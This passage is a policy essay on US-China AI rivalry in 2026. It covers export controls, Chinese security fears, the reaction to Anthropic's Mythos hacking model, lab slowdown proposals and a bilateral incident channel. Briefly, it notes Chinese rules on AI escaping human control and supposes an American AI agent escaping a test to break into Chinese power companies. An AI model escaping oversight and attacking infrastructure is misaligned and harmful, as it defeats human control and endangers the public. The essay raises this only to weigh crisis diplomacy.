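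The current government is even blunter. Its AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, says the country is in a race for "global dominance in super intelligence". But "super intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's name for AI, under a September executive order announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). An official who talks about SI might therefore mean a chatbot, a chip or a machine that far exceeds human ability.

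According to the website, dominance also matters because whoever has the largest SI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This is closer to an ambition to supply the world's AI than to a plan for disabling Chinese data centres. Donald Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", is compatible with either.

Beijing might not find the distinction very reassuring. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use the new term. Chinese accounts of their meetings, however, have kept referring to AI. A cautious Chinese analyst can't assume that a government announcing a race for superintelligence is competing only for market share.

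American chip policy is also hard to interpret. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but licenses sales of the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls second-tier. A government convinced that a few months' lead would be decisive is unlikely to sell its main rival chips that could help close the gap. The licences suggest that the administration sees AI as a very important industry in which it wants both a lead and revenue.

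In mid-November the Commerce Department closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, which were full of chips they couldn't buy. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks chips are more likely than normal to be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries.

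One threshold in the U.S. data-center chip rule is 12 million units of the government's measure of processing performance, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That equals roughly 750 H100s, so the rule seems to cover customers far too small to train a frontier model.

Whether or not this was the intent, the rule gives Washington a small part of an enforcement capability, because the United States will now learn something about Chinese computing in third countries without using spies. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone, as governments normally do in a trade dispute.

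In August the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) advised the US government to open diplomatic channels with China that would include AGI on the agenda. It also recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. This is advice rather than policy, and preparing for an emergency isn't the same as planning to cause one. Still, a Chinese reader would probably pay more attention to the proposed exercise than to the proposed talks.

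### What Beijing says it fears

China's latest five-year plan makes AI central and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, rightly quotes the phrase as evidence of fierce competition. But it doesn't show that China wants to reach superintelligence first, because a country could seize the commanding heights with better factories, robots and chips.

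The most revealing statement may be an article by Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six AI risks, starting with a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security, and so to the Communist Party's hold on power. Chen feared that hostile forces would use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. He also mentioned hacking.

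American strategists mostly worry about AI becoming able to find submarines. If Chen's order of priorities reflects the leadership's, Beijing could become alarmed much earlier than that, when American AI looked able to weaken the party from inside. A power enforcing a halt would have to spy inside China, which is close to what a security minister already fears. A promise to leave China's nuclear weapons alone would not ease this fear.

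Chinese officials have also long worried about the military balance. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage strategic stability. The paper predates ChatGPT, so the concern can't be a reaction to American talk of superintelligence.

Chinese policy also addresses loss of control. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), China introduced a safety framework in 2024 that covers AI systems acting on their own in ways that rival human control, and developed it further in 2025. The government is now turning those principles into rules under which AI agents leave decisions to the user. Beijing's recognition of this danger is encouraging because cooperation depends on a shared danger of this kind in both Root's model and Roussel and colleagues' model. But China gives up little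 by regulating agents and would give up a great deal by accepting a halt, and none of these documents shows that its leaders fear a loss of control enough to accept one.

A paper on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but that AI may also cause dangers no country can manage alone. It concludes that safety should be part of high-level talks with the United States. Scholars at a leading Chinese university don't speak for the government, but this view is close to what Xi has said in public.

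When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the warning about "major setbacks" in relations concerns Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought an American AI project was about to subjugate them, one might expect them to at least hint at a threat about that too, though they might do so in private.

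### The reaction to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that only selected organisations could use it, to secure their own software. China couldn't get the model, so this is a small test of how a rival reacts to a visible American lead in an offensive capability. Breaking into foreign computers is one way an enforcing power could disable AI projects.

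By June, Chinese cybersecurity firms and state universities were building autonomous AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Some of this may have been marketing, since security firms like to advertise an answer to the latest threat. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China was promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed American model. A month later, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but didn't claim that anyone had used either against China.

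China worried, complained fairly politely and tried to build its own version, rather than giving in or reacting aggressively. This was racing, but only in one field, and much of it was defensive.

Mythos gave China relatively little reason to feel threatened. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. That month Anthropic also released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. China could reasonably expect to catch up. Mythos also belonged to a company that said it wanted to fix software, rather than to a government that said it wanted to shut down Chinese laboratories. If China still tried to match it, people who think a lead would deter rivals need to explain why a more threatening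 lead would make China try less hard. Their best answer is that seven months is too short to discourage anyone, which the Mythos case can't test.

### Which of the feared responses have appeared

Critics of an open bid for the power to enforce a halt expect rivals to race, hide, disperse or strike. Rivals already appear to be racing, hiding and dispersing, but ordinary rivalry explains most of this.

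China is certainly competing, but it is harder to tell whether it is racing to superintelligence, because a country that can't get enough chips looks much like one that isn't trying. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took 100 days at Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger if both used their chips equally well. China could combine several sites, and these figures don't compare the two countries' total capacity. But the gap suggests that Beijing might want to race and lack the computing capacity to do it well.

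Chinese companies can buy the H200, the best American chip legally open to them, with a licence, so their orders help distinguish how much computing power China wants from how much it can get. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had placed few orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence in 2028 and feared being second would surely take every chip it could get. China seems to be giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later, which makes sense only if it expects the contest to last.

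A less comforting possibility is that Chinese companies did not need the H200 while they could rent or smuggle better chips. The November rule should help to show which explanation is right. If H200 orders rise sharply once renting becomes difficult, what looked like restraint was partly a result of access to better chips.

Chinese developers' preference for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is also evidence against an all-out race. A government that believed the first superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. However, releasing models openly is also a sensible strategy for companies that are behind and want users, and Beijing could stop it at any time. These signs are consistent with Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but none of them rules out a secret project.

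American officials suspect a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed International, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to Tang. Neither activity looks like preparation to survive American enforcement. If the suspicion is correct, the people involved were hiding chips from export inspectors. The rented computing is in places the United States can reach far more easily than it can reach China, and a new American rule could cut off access overnight. A government preparing for enforcement would put its most important computing inside its own borders, preferably underground.

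Under the export controls, however, Chinese companies may be learning to buy chips through intermediaries and conceal who is using them, which they could also do under a halt. Each tightening of the rules also makes Chinese chips more attractive relative to imported ones. If China eventually makes enough of its own, the United States will lose its control over the supply and much of its knowledge of where the chips go.

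There is no public sign of a strike meant to stop an American AI project. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but he cited them as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead and did not describe the attacks as attempts to halt the laboratories' work. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres this year, but as part of a war that had other causes.

This record is reassuring about the present. China has responded to limited American advantages by building substitutes, finding ways round the rules and objecting in public. The record is a weaker guide to the future, because the United States has not openly sought the power to stop other countries' AI projects and nobody has seen how China would respond if it did. China could respond to a much larger provocation in the same ways or quite differently.

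### Proposals to slow down

Companies have recently proposed restraint, and Beijing reacted to one proposal with hostility. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, including cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Trump played down the call, saying the United States was ahead.

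This plan would have China slow down while it is already behind, under restrictions designed to keep it behind. Unsurprisingly, officials in Beijing responded mainly to the restrictions.

The companies went further at the end of November. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits only when they can show adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared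 Kaplan replied in December that perplexity is easy to game.

A more basic difficulty with either proposal is that China couldn't verify compliance. It can't measure the perplexity of a model inside an American laboratory, or tell from satellite images that a company has postponed a training run. Voluntary pacing might make American AI safer, but it would need some form of inspection to reassure a rival. Neither company can grant a foreign government access to American secrets on its own authority.

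### What the two governments have agreed

Governments could arrange inspections but so far have agreed on much less. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American account refers to risks and benefits of "super intelligence", while the Chinese one also mentions preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant at the time to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

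Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his view that the two would keep competing but had to cooperate to avoid misunderstandings. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved.

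That last point extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could lower the risk of a "flash war" between automated systems, but it wouldn't restrain an enforcing power much, because a president can personally approve an attack on a data centre.

Lonergan compares the dialogue and the incident channel to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that reduce the chance of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. She argues that they are not arms control. They have no verification or enforcement, and they don't change the balance of AI power.

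Such measures could be valuable during the window. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese power companies. Beijing might take this for the start of an attack, but a channel would let Washington say at once that it was an accident and help to stop it. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

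The channel's usefulness also depends on what else the United States is doing. Chinese leaders might accept a US explanation that an incident was an accident if they saw the United States as a commercial rival. But if Washington had announced that it was building the means to disable Chinese AI projects, they would have to consider that an attacker would give the same explanation.
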